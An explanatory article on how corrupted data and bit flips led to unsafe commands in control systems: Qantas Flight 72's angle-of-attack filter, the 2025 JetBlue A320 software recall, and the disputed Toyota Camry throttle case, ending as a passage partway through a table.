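Read as an altitude, the two 1 bits add up to 36,864 feet, and lower bits supply the remaining 148 feet. Read as an angle, the same two bits add up to 45 + 5.625 = 50.625 degrees. Multiplying 144, the number that 10010000 represents in binary, by the value of bit 20, 180/512 of a degree, gives the same angle.

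The flight data recorder stored only these eight bits and the sign of each angle, and most of the spikes it recorded were exactly 50.625 degrees. Any altitude from 36,864 to 37,119 feet produces that number, so it recurred while the aircraft cruised near 37,000 feet. A second recorder omitted the 45-degree bit but had a finer resolution, and according to the ATSB it recorded the same spike as 5.801 degrees. The extra 0.176 degrees comes from bit 19, which is also a one at 37,012 feet.

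Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, provides stronger evidence. The aircraft was cruising at Mach 0.82, but most of the spikes in Mach number were to 0.128, which also matched the bits for 37,000 feet. As the aircraft descended, the false Mach numbers changed with its altitude. Overall, 88% of them exactly matched the bits for the aircraft's altitude at that moment.

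Mislabelled altitudes do not explain every spike. Late in the flight, the recorder logged angles of 16.875 degrees, which would represent about 12,300 feet if they were mislabelled altitudes. One of these came less than two minutes before touchdown, when the aircraft must have been much lower. The ATSB concluded that many of the spikes were mislabelled values but did not identify a source for all of them.

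The parity bit could not reveal the swap because the unit calculated the bit after its processor module had combined the label and value. The angle was also within the unit's valid output range of −40 to +90 degrees.

### How the filter worked

The flight control computers had a filter to protect them from a bad angle of attack. Each unit had its own sensor, a small vane that turns with the airflow. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. Each computer processed their readings as follows:

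1. In normal operation, it averaged sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change.
2. It compared all three readings 25 times a second. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle reading, the computer ignored both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stayed too far from the middle one for more than a second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. After the hold, it used the average of sensor 3 and the remaining good sensor.
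4. If the deviation had ended sooner, the computer took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 when the hold expired. It accepted this one sample without comparing the sensors or limiting the change, and then resumed normal operation.

This handled most errors well. A sensor that jumped to a wrong value and stayed there failed the one-second test before the hold ended. A single short spike was over before the hold expired, and any further spikes that began and ended during the hold had no effect. But in step 4, the computer accepted a second spike as a good reading if it was present exactly when the hold expired.

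The timeline below uses the angles from Airbus's simulation of the first dive, with sensor 3 assumed to agree with sensor 2. The end of the first spike and the start of the second are illustrative.

| Seconds after first spike begins | Sensor 1 | Sensors 2 and 3 | Computer's action | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averages sensors 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | Detects the deviation and starts the hold | 2.3° |
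| 0.2 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Continues the hold | 2.3° |
| 1.1 | 50.6° | 2.3° | Continues the hold, ignoring the second spike | 2.3° |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | Ends the hold and averages sensors 1 and 2 unchecked | about 26° |
| 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Limits the rate at which the angle returns to normal | falling from 26° |

Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computer never rejected unit 1. The middle of the three readings stayed at 2.3 degrees, so a simple vote that selected it would have kept the aircraft level.

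### Why Airbus didn't use a simple vote

The computers used the middle reading for most other quantities from the units. Angle of attack was an exception because sensors 2 and 3 were on the same side. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both could be wrong in the same way, which would make the middle reading wrong too.

Airbus had seen a version of this problem before. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. The algorithm came from the smaller A320 and had no hold. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold in the redesign that followed.

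Engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so they made the computer take a current reading before it could start another hold. This kept repeated spikes from freezing the angle value indefinitely, but the computer did not check that reading, which let the second spike through.

### From a false angle to a dive

The false angle of 26 degrees triggered two automatic responses. The stall protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down movement from the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. A separate function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 degrees. The computers held these commands for about 1.8 seconds, overriding the captain's sidestick.

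The computers switched off the stall protection if the angle they were using exceeded 30 degrees. The original spike of 50.6 degrees would have crossed that limit, but averaging had reduced it to 26, so the protection stayed on and could still respond to the false value.

The aircraft also had safeguards against a faulty flight control computer. Each computer did its calculations in two separate channels, which sampled the sensors at slightly different times. When the false angle appeared, the channels' results briefly differed, and computer 1 stopped controlling the elevators. Computer 3 took over as master, detected a mismatch between its own channels and shut down, leaving computer 2 in charge. But all three ran the same software, so changing computers did not remove the flaw in the filter.

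During the second dive, computers 2 and 3 also reported faults. The system then switched to a more limited control mode without the stall protection, and the elevators moved only 5.4 degrees.

No recorder captured the exact sequence of spikes, because each sampled the angle only once a second. Airbus inferred the sequence by feeding different spikes into an engineering simulator and comparing the resulting elevator movements with the recorded ones. Two spikes, with the second lasting about 0.4 seconds beyond the hold, reproduced the first dive with an elevator movement of 10 degrees, compared with the recorded 10.3. Reproducing the second dive took at least four spikes and two holds. The explanation fits the recorded data well, although the exact timing is a reconstruction.

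### The missing failure scenario

Airbus's safety analysis had identified the result, a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". It listed only one cause, two units sending similar wrong angles at the same time, which Airbus calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

The analysis relied partly on a list of possible failures supplied by each unit's manufacturer. The list for this model did not include repeated spikes marked as valid. Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. Its engineers could inject false sensor values into their simulator but told the ATSB that testing every combination was impractical. They considered both spikes and lasting errors from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them.

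The certifying authority was unlikely to find the problem either. According to EASA, regulators would not normally look closely at this kind of design change unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem.

### Why the unit did not detect its own fault

Unit 1 had built-in tests and regularly ran a cyclic redundancy check on its software. These could detect damaged instructions and many hardware faults, but none checked whether an air data value had the right label. The unit reported a fault in its inertial part, and the crew responded by switching the captain's display to inertial data from unit 3. But the fault message gave them no reason to turn off unit 1's air data.

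Within seconds of the first bad data, units 2 and 3 recorded that altitude or airspeed values were not arriving from unit 1 at the proper rate. The aircraft classed this as a maintenance fault with no effect on the flight, so the crew didn't see it. A warning from unit 3 about unit 1's air data did not appear until 13:13, half an hour after the first dive.

An earlier warning could have helped on Flight 72. On 27 December 2008, a different unit on another Qantas A330 began sending similar spikes. By then Airbus had told crews to switch off both parts of a unit after an inertial fault message. The crew turned off the air data 28 seconds after the failure began, and the aircraft did not dive.

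### Looking for the cause

Investigators traced the corruption to the processor module because it was the only part of the unit that could directly affect the air data, the inertial data and the test records. FlightGlobal reported their finding that the problem "very likely" lay in how the processor packaged and queued data. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, examined many possible mechanisms but could not identify the exact one, according to the ATSB's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) failure*.

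The ATSB judged the following triggers unlikely:

- a software bug or corrupted software
- a hardware fault
- temperature, vibration or other physical conditions
- electromagnetic interference from the aircraft, from other equipment on board or from outside

Engineers tested unit 1's circuit boards separately, examined components under high magnification and subjected the unit to rapid changes in temperature and vibration, but found nothing relevant. They also exposed an equivalent unit to interference at about 2.5 times the design specification.

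In May 2009, investigators checked whether the naval communications station near Learmonth could have interfered with unit 1. They flew the same aircraft near the station for about two hours with sensors beside the unit's wiring, and found nothing unusual. The unit had also failed in September 2006, about 980 km north of Learmonth, and the December 2008 failure happened 650 km south of it. About 29% of the airline's A330 flights passed within 1,500 km of Learmonth, so the failures' locations were less of a coincidence than they seemed.

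That left a single event upset, or another effect of a particle striking a chip, as a possible cause. The unit worked normally after a restart, as it would after an upset, but other faults can also clear that way. Units of the same model sometimes stopped sending data for the rest of a flight and recovered when restarted, and in 2009 the manufacturer was still trying to find out why. A particle strike also leaves no mark that a later test could find, and unit 1 had stored no fault messages from the flight. The ATSB therefore had too little evidence to confirm or exclude a particle strike.

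A random particle strike alone would not explain why two of the three known failures happened in the same unit. The manufacturer had built more than 8,000 units of this model. If each had been equally likely to fail, the chance of two of three failures happening in the same unit would have been roughly 1 in 2,700. The ATSB concluded that a rare trigger had probably acted on hardware slightly more susceptible than normal. That trigger could still have been a particle strike.

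The susceptibility also makes the average failure rate misleading. All units of this model together had three failures in over 128 million operating hours, or about one every 43 million hours. The unit on Flight 72 had failed twice in about 30,000 hours.

### The redesign

Airbus issued its first instructions for crews eight days after the accident and revised them twice. It made the second revision because the crew in December could not shut down the inertial part. EASA made the procedures mandatory.

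The permanent correction removed the 1.2-second hold. The new software still averages sensors 1 and 2 but adds checks for consistency among all three sensors, as the ATSB's *Angle of attack processing algorithm* describes. It also monitors each sensor for repeated spikes, including those too short to fail the old one-second test, and if it finds them, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Qantas had the first version on its A330s by November 2009. The A320, the type involved in the 2025 JetBlue incident, used a different filter without a hold.

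Northrop Grumman had a harder task because it didn't know what to repair. It tried comparing the labels and values the unit should send with those it sent, but this slowed other tasks that had to run many times a second. According to the ATSB (2011), the company instead made an existing test of the unit's output more sensitive. The test now needs two consecutive failures instead of three. Trouble on two output channels is now enough to stop the affected part from transmitting, whereas previously every channel had to fail before the unit reported a fault that serious. The change makes another such failure easier to detect but does not prevent it.

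### Why the design still met the safety rules

Certification rules for large aircraft allow failures to be more frequent if their effects are less severe. A "catastrophic" failure, such as one that destroys the aircraft, should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A "hazardous" one, which may seriously injure a small proportion of the occupants, should occur no more than once in 10 million.

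The ATSB classed the dives as hazardous rather than catastrophic because a worse outcome was very unlikely. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, but the filter would reject a unit after one second. The function that added the other 6 degrees worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. In Airbus's simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

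Flight 72 was the only known dive of this kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, which puts the observed rate within the limit for a hazardous failure. But a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. By standard statistics, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million, and the higher of these rates exceeds the limit. The observed rate was also about 36 times Airbus's own target, which was stricter than the rules required, of less than one such failure in a billion hours.

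## The 2025 Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command from its pilots, as Flight 72 had done 17 years earlier. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus and aviation regulators told airlines to remove one version of the flight control software from about 6,000 aircraft. Airbus linked the problem to intense solar radiation, but solar activity was low on the day of the flight, and investigators have not established what went wrong.

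### A drop of 100 feet

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary report in January 2026, and the text is available on the independent site NTSB Reports. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped. It lost about 100 feet, less than the length of an A320. Of the 124 people on board, four flight attendants and 18 passengers were hurt. The crew diverted to Tampa without further incident.

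Many accounts make the initial drop sound like a plunge. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's solar research centre, calls it a "dramatic descent", although it also gives the figure of 100 feet. The aircraft later descended a long way only because the crew decided to land, and AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) describes that descent as precautionary.

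Some reports also got the crew's role or the injuries wrong. The aviation newsletter Visual Approach (2025) reported that the pilots took manual control, but the autopilot stayed on throughout. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that nobody was injured, but the NTSB's count of injured people rose from 10 in early November to 22 in January. Even a small loss of altitude can injure people, because a sudden change in the aircraft's vertical motion can throw them out of their seats.

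### The switch between computers

An A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. They turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the elevators, which pitch the aircraft, and the ailerons, which roll it. They also keep the aircraft within safe limits. Normally ELAC 2 controls the elevators, and ELAC 1 takes over if ELAC 2 fails. Three spoiler elevator computers provide further backup. According to *Astronomy*, all five computers constantly check each other's calculations.

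JetBlue reported a pitch fault in ELAC 2 to the FAA. The airline's technical staff used flight recorder data to identify that computer as the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, adds in a short note, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", a transfer of control from one ELAC to the other. The BEA was passing on preliminary information from the US authorities, and AeroInside quotes an NTSB notice of 7 November with almost the same wording.

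ELAC 2 might have moved the elevators wrongly until a check detected the error and switched control to ELAC 1, or the switchover itself might have disturbed the elevators. A bit flip is compatible with both sequences, since it could also have produced the fault that triggered the switchover. The NTSB did not mention a switchover in its January report.

Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the ELAC. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot fault during switchovers (AirlineGeeks, *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*).

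### The order of 28 November

On 28 November 2025, Airbus sent airlines an alert titled *Removal of ELAC B L104*. It identified a vulnerability in one version of the computer, the ELAC B, when it ran the L104 software standard. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight.

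EASA made this mandatory the same day through its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November. Aircraft that still had L104 could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. The FAA issued a matching order, and its *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warned that the malfunction could cause the "loss of continued safe flight and landing". The regulators were responding to this possible outcome, which was far worse than what had happened on Flight 1230.

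On many aircraft, a technician loaded L103+ into each ELAC in turn, which Airbus estimated would take three hours. Some computers could not accept new software on board, and some aircraft had no equipment for loading it. In those cases, airlines had to replace both ELACs with units that already contained L103+. Kammel and Philip, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that about 1,000 older jets needed a "hardware upgrade". Airbus's instructions show that this meant exchanging computers and did not involve a redesigned chip.

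The recall affected only part of the A320 family. The FAA directive covered 2,007 US-registered aircraft, of which only about 550 potentially needed the change. Some aircraft with L104 were excluded because Airbus limited the recall to the newer A320neo family and to older aircraft with either upturned wingtips, called sharklets, or a function that reduces loads on the wings. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed to be modified (Airbus, 2025).

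### What L104 was for

L104 was part of Safety Beyond Standard, an Airbus programme that offers safety improvements beyond what the rules require. One of the programme's aims is to prevent pilots from losing control in flight. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists L104 under improvements that keep flight envelope protection available. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely.

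The computers normally prevent the pilots from leaving this range. If enough sensors or computers fail, the aircraft switches to alternate law, a mode in which some of these protections no longer work. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes a software upgrade that keeps a limit on how far the nose can rise in alternate law. If a pilot holds the stick back for too long, the limit delays a possible stall. Airbus placed this function and L104 under the same heading, so L104 probably included it.

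The upgrade therefore gave the computer another way to change the aircraft's pitch. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* also says the software was designed to protect against loss of control. But nobody has shown publicly that the new protection moved the elevators on Flight 1230. The autopilot was also still working, so the aircraft had no obvious reason to be in alternate law.

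### How software can increase the danger from particles

Software can change how often a particle strike on a chip leads to a dangerous command, by removing a defence or adding a function that bypasses one, but it cannot change how often strikes happen. Peter Ladkin made the same distinction on the System Safety mailing list two days after the recall began. He could see how software could make a computer more resilient to particles, but the only way he could readily see to make it more susceptible was to remove code that had made it resilient.

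To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flight control computer has one upset every 200 flight hours, and under its old software one upset in 10 million causes a dangerous elevator command. That command would occur once in 2 billion flight hours. Suppose a new version then stores one critical value without a second copy, so that one upset in 100,000 causes the command. It would now occur once in 20 million hours, which a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, accumulates in about a year. A software gap that testers might never encounter could therefore cause an incident in a large fleet, even though the chips are the same and particles strike them no more often.

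A new program could open such a gap in several ways:

- It might keep a critical value in one copy where the old program kept three.
- It might send a command to the elevators without a comparison against another channel's result.
- It might accept a wider range of values, so that a corrupted number passes a plausibility check.
- It might hold data for longer in a part of the processor that error-correcting codes do not protect.

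Daniels guesses that L104 introduced functions that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software had too few protections of its own, such as triple copies of critical data. He had no access to the code, and Airbus has not confirmed his explanation. Matthew Owens, the Reading space physicist, similarly told Astronomy that the older software presumably keeps the resulting glitch from becoming serious.

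Airbus's alert gives some support to this picture. Older software on the ELAC B did not have the vulnerability, and neither did any software on another version of the computer, the ELAC E. So the ELAC B hardware was not enough to cause the problem without the L104 software. The alert does not identify the missing defence, and Airbus has published no code or fault analysis that would. According to a message on the System Safety mailing list, Thales told Reuters that the function in question depended on software "not under Thales' responsibility".

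Daniels also finds it surprising that an upset happened so soon after L104's release. But Airbus had listed L104 in its catalogue by February 2024, some 20 months before Flight 1230. How surprising the timing is depends on how many hours aircraft had flown with L104 by then, which Airbus has not published.

### Was the Sun responsible?

In its public statement of 28 November, Airbus (2025) said analysis of the event had revealed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data" critical to flight controls. Its alert to airlines referred to exposure to solar flares. Both documents describe a weakness in the computer, and neither states that a flare affected Flight 1230, though many readers understandably concluded that one had. In August 2026, Euronews' *Space storms could put airline passengers at radiation risk, scientists warn* (2026) still attributed the grounding to "a vulnerability caused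 by intense solar radiation".

Space scientists questioned Airbus's explanation almost at once. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, called the reference to intense radiation "somewhat puzzling", because the aircraft would have met only normal levels for its altitude on 30 October. The large solar event came almost two weeks later, on 11 November. Visual Approach checked satellite measurements of X-rays, electrons and solar protons and found nothing unusual on 30 October or in the week before.

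A particle could still have caused the upset, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive even when the Sun is quiet. SIDC considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause. Owens also said cosmic rays were a possible source but stressed that nobody yet knew whether a particle had affected the flight.

Ordinary background radiation can explain why a rare fault would eventually appear. At its peak, the November storm briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times the normal level. Even if the entire fleet had been exposed to that level for three hours, the storm would have caused only as many upsets as 30 hours of ordinary flying, far fewer than the background would cause in a year. Because the storm added so little exposure, the absence of any known pitch-down during it, which Visual Approach notes, is weak evidence that the computers could withstand radiation.

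The evidence that a particle of any kind was responsible is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out everything except a single event upset. If that account is right, the argument is serious, but it depends on Airbus having considered every possible cause. Airbus's analysis before Flight 72 missed the scenario that occurred on that flight. Airbus has not published the simulator results, so outside experts can't check which alternatives it considered or how it excluded them.

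The authorities have been more cautious than Airbus. In their directives, EASA and the FAA cited only an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor and did not mention radiation. In January, the NTSB wrote that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. The NTSB did not mention particles either.

### Where the investigation stands

The NTSB is still investigating and has not announced a cause. Thales examined the two ELACs at its plant in Châtellerault, France, with NTSB investigators present. The investigation also covers other components, which went to their own manufacturers for data recovery and testing. Germany's accident investigators later joined the inquiry, with a Northrop Grumman subsidiary as their technical adviser.

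On 8 July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still prohibits L104 on the aircraft covered by the recall. Airlines may now install L103+ or a later ELAC that Airbus approves for those aircraft, but the directive names no software standard to replace L104. Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026), published in February, no longer lists L104 and offers no successor. Daniels assumes that Airbus will eventually reintroduce the new functions with better protection against upsets.

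## Toyota's electronic throttle: the disputed bit flip

In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped down an exit ramp from an Oklahoma highway and crashed, seriously injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In 2013, an expert witness told a jury that a failure of the car's throttle software was the most likely cause, and that one flipped bit could have triggered that failure. The jury found Toyota liable. But NASA engineers had already studied the same model for the US road safety regulator and not found that its electronics caused unintended acceleration. In 2016, a critic argued that the expert's explanation did not fit the crash. The car kept no record of a software fault, so the dispute is about what could have happened and how likely it was.

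### From the pedal to the throttle

The throttle is a valve that controls how much air enters the engine, and so how much power the engine produces. In older cars a mechanical linkage connects it to the accelerator pedal. Toyota replaced the linkage with electronics in the 2002 Camry. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer works out how far the throttle should open, and an electric motor turns the valve. If the motor loses power, springs return the valve to a position slightly more open than at idle.

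The computer has two chips. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), the main processor calculates the throttle command and controls fuel and ignition. The second chip converts the sensors' voltages into numbers and monitors the main processor. Either chip can cut power to the throttle motor.

A driver can normally stop the car with the brakes even if the throttle is open. But the brakes use engine vacuum to multiply the force of the driver's foot, and pumping them with the throttle wide open uses up that vacuum. The regulator found that holding a car against a wide-open throttle took 15 to 44 pounds of pedal force with vacuum and an average of 175 pounds without it (cited in Koopman, 2014, *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*).

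### One bit for each task

The main processor's software consists of 24 tasks. Some control the spark timing in each cylinder, for example, and another measures wheel speed. An operating system switches the processor between tasks many times a second. It tracks them in a table in memory with one bit for each task. The bit is 1 when the task is active, and the operating system skips any task whose bit is 0.

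When every task is active, the table holds 24 ones. If one of them flips to 0, the operating system stops running the corresponding task, which engineers call task death, and keeps running the other 23. The engine keeps turning because the tasks for fuel and spark still run. The stopped task's instructions are undamaged, and its last results stay in memory, where other tasks continue to read them. The operating system does not treat the 0 as an error, because 0 is a valid entry.

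Restarting the car sets up the table again, which repairs the fault and removes the evidence.

### Barr's chain of events

In 2011, lawyers for people suing Toyota hired the software engineer Michael Barr (*An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr, 2013). He and his colleagues had access to Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland for about 18 months. The code is confidential, and the court called the most important task "Task X" to conceal its name. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that Barr nicknamed it the "kitchen-sink" task because it did so much.

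The slides that Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, showed the jury in Bookout v. Toyota describe this sequence:

1. Something corrupts the task table in memory.
2. Task X stops. It normally converts the pedal's position into a throttle command and also runs the cruise control.
3. The throttle stays open. A separate task reads the throttle command from memory and drives the motor. With Task X dead, the command keeps its last value, and moving the accelerator pedal has no effect.
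4. The fail-safes stop too. NASA had identified five, ranging from reduced power to a complete engine shutdown, and Barr found that all five ran inside Task X.
5. The watchdog timer does not reset the computer. A hardware timer routine restarts the watchdog whether or not Task X is running. Of the 24 tasks, the watchdog could detect the death of only one.

A particle could cause the corruption in step 1. Barr found that the main processor's memory had no error-correcting code (ECC). Toyota's software kept second copies of many important values, but not of the task table or the throttle command.

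Faulty software could also corrupt the table. Programs keep temporary data in an area of memory called the stack, which fills up as one function calls another. Barr calculated that the Camry's 4,096-byte stack could become 94% full, leaving about 250 bytes. His figure left out functions that call themselves, which can use much more stack space. The operating system's data lay just beyond the stack, so an overflow could have overwritten the table.

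The second chip had one defence that could still work after Task X died, called the brake echo check. If the driver pressed or released the brake and the main processor did not respond correctly, the second chip closed the throttle to idle after about a fifth of a second and stalled the engine about three seconds later. But the check depended on a change at the brake pedal, so if the driver was already braking when Task X died, it would not act until the driver's foot came completely off the pedal, which few people would do in a runaway car. Barr argued that the chip should instead have reset the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said Toyota could have added this at no cost per car.

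### Killing tasks in real cars

Testers stopped tasks in running Camrys to see what would happen when a task died. In one test, Task X died while the cruise control was accelerating the car back to its set speed of 68 mph. Task X should have detected when the car reached that speed, but it was no longer running, so the car kept accelerating past 90 mph. The acceleration lasted 30 seconds, and no fail-safe acted until the driver used the brake.

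In another test, the driver was already pressing the brake when Task X died at about 45 mph. The accelerator stopped affecting the car's speed, and no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds. The brake echo check closed the throttle only after the driver took their foot off the brake.

For each task, Barr also listed what happened when only that task died. He drew on the source code and on vehicle tests, including tests by Toyota's expert.

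| Response to the death of one task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Watchdog resets the computer | 1 |
| Engine stalls or loses power without any action by the driver | 4 |
| Engine stalls or loses power only after the driver moves a pedal | 4 |
| No detection in at least one test | 15 |

Most of the 15 tasks whose deaths went undetected controlled the spark or measured speeds, and losing them would not necessarily make the car accelerate. There are also more than 16 million (2²⁴) combinations of live and dead tasks, far too many to test.

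The tests are good evidence of what a car does once Task X has died. Because the testers killed the tasks themselves, the results don't show how often a task would die in ordinary driving, or whether one ever has.

### Koopman's argument about containment

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also testified for the plaintiffs. He had not read the source code, and his main objection was to the system's design. He argued that no safety-critical system should have a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure alone can make the system dangerous. On this view, a throttle can be unsafe even if nobody has found the bug that would open it.

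Koopman told the jury that engineers prevent such failures by dividing a computer into fault containment regions (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). A fault in one region can have any effect there but cannot corrupt another region. Toyota's design had two chips, but he considered them a single region because they shared inputs and depended on each other's data. The signals from both pedal sensors passed through the same converter on the second chip, so one fault there could corrupt both. Many fail-safes also ran on the processor they were supposed to check, which Koopman compared to proofreading your own paper, where you never catch every mistake.

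The simplest safe design he described has two processors with separate inputs. They exchange readings and results, and both shut down or restart if they disagree.

NASA's description of the hardware partly supports Koopman. NASA classed the throttle control as a single-channel system with a monitor that could disconnect it, plus a separate way to limit the engine by cutting fuel. It saw these layers as protection against single failures and some double failures. Koopman replied that such self-tests and monitors catch most faults but not all, which he thought inadequate for a throttle.

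He also estimated how often such faults might occur. Published rates range from one hardware fault per 10,000 hours to one per 100,000 hours for each chip. At the lower rate, and assuming that 2% of faults are dangerous, a chip would have 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year. If each were driven for an hour a day, the cars from one model year would run for a total of 157 million hours a year and have about 31 dangerous faults, or one every 12 days.

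This is not an estimate of how many cars run away, because the rates are general figures for chips, a "dangerous" fault need not open the throttle, and fail-safes would catch some of the faults. NASA found that drivers reported about one unintended acceleration a year per 100,000 vehicles, from all causes, which is about four reports a year for 430,000 cars. Many drivers presumably don't report what happened.

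### What NASA tested

NASA's study began in March 2010, after Toyota had recalled cars whose floor mats could trap the accelerator and others whose pedals could stick. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted to know whether the electronics could also cause unintended acceleration. NASA concentrated on the 2005 Camry, the same model and year as Bookout's car.

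The engineers took several approaches:

- They searched more than 280,000 lines of software for faults with automated tools and built models of the functions that control the throttle.
- They simulated electrical failures on test benches and in cars.
- They examined six cars bought from owners who had complained, and exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.
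- They reviewed 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration made to NHTSA between 2000 and 2010, of which 3,054 concerned Toyotas. Reports rose with publicity, but not consistently when a model switched to the electronic throttle.

NASA found that a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the outputs of the two sensors in one pedal. This fault could make the throttle jump open by up to about 15 degrees, but the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal.

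NASA could think of only two ways for the electronics to open the throttle wide without recording a fault. In the first, both pedal sensors would fail in exactly the right way to imitate a pressed pedal, but NASA found no sign of this in the complainants' cars. In the second, the main processor would open the throttle by mistake while still controlling fuel and ignition, resetting the watchdog timer and communicating normally with the second chip. NASA searched the software for a single corrupted value that could cause this and found none.

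NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had reported. It also wrote that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that such complex software has no errors. Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, went further when he announced the results in 2011, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

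### What NASA believed about the memory

NASA's report states that the main processor's working memory had hardware that could correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two. Barr told the jury that this was false for the 2005 Camry and that somebody had misinformed NASA. Koopman agrees that the memory had no such protection and writes that the information apparently came from Toyota. Exponent, an engineering firm that worked for Toyota, also claimed in a public report that the memory had this protection. None of this proves that anyone meant to mislead NASA.

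The mistake matters because NASA relied on ECC when it considered whether cosmic rays could make a Toyota accelerate. NASA listed four protections for the processor and memory: ECC, second copies of critical values, the watchdog, and checks between the two processors. If Barr is right, there was no ECC, the second copies did not cover the task table or the throttle command, and the watchdog could not detect the death of Task X. The checks between the processors helped only if the driver pressed or released the brake.

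Barr says NASA also had the wrong figure for stack usage. Toyota had told NASA that the stack was at most 41% full, while Barr's figure was 94%. NASA never received the second chip's software, which Barr's team later reviewed.

These gaps weaken NASA's finding on memory corruption, but they do not affect its tests of pedals, wiring and interference. Even working ECC would not have detected a wrong value that faulty software wrote to memory.

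### The trial and the verdict

In a US civil case, the plaintiffs have to show that their explanation is more likely than not. Barr could not identify the exact fault, partly, he said, because Toyota had failed to record software errors. He concluded that the death of Task X was more likely than the alternatives. Photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical problem. The car left about 150 feet of skid marks, and another expert calculated that it should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. There was also witness evidence that Bookout was alert and braking.

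Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. Its software expert said that no realistic fault in the electronics explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure.

*Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reports that the jury decided against Toyota on 24 October 2013. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's family. *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability* (Bagnara, 2021) quotes an Associated Press report that the jurors also found "reckless disregard" for the rights of others, which allowed them to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled before they did, and soon began negotiating settlements in about 300 other injury cases. It continued to deny that the throttle system was defective. As of 2014, Koopman knew of no other case about Toyota's software that had gone to trial.

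In March 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a US criminal investigation. The penalty concerned only what Toyota had concealed about floor mats and sticking pedals, although Truthout's *Why Toyota Is Settling Its Sudden Acceleration Cases* linked it to possible electronic faults.

### The case against Barr's explanation

In December 2016, the software engineer David Cummings published a detailed critique of Barr's testimony in an engineering magazine. He accepted that Toyota's software probably had bugs, as nearly all complex software does, but he objected that Barr had not connected any of them to the crash.

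Cummings began with how Bookout used the pedals. Bookout had testified that she braked to leave the highway. Barr agreed that she slowed successfully and that the trouble began on the exit ramp, and he assumed that she never pressed the wrong pedal. Cummings then considered where Bookout's foot could have been when Task X stopped running.

| Foot position when Task X dies | Last throttle command | Result when she brakes |
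|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator | Open | The brake echo check closes the throttle after about 0.2 seconds |
| On the brake | Idle, because Task X had already registered that she released the accelerator | The brakes stop the car normally |
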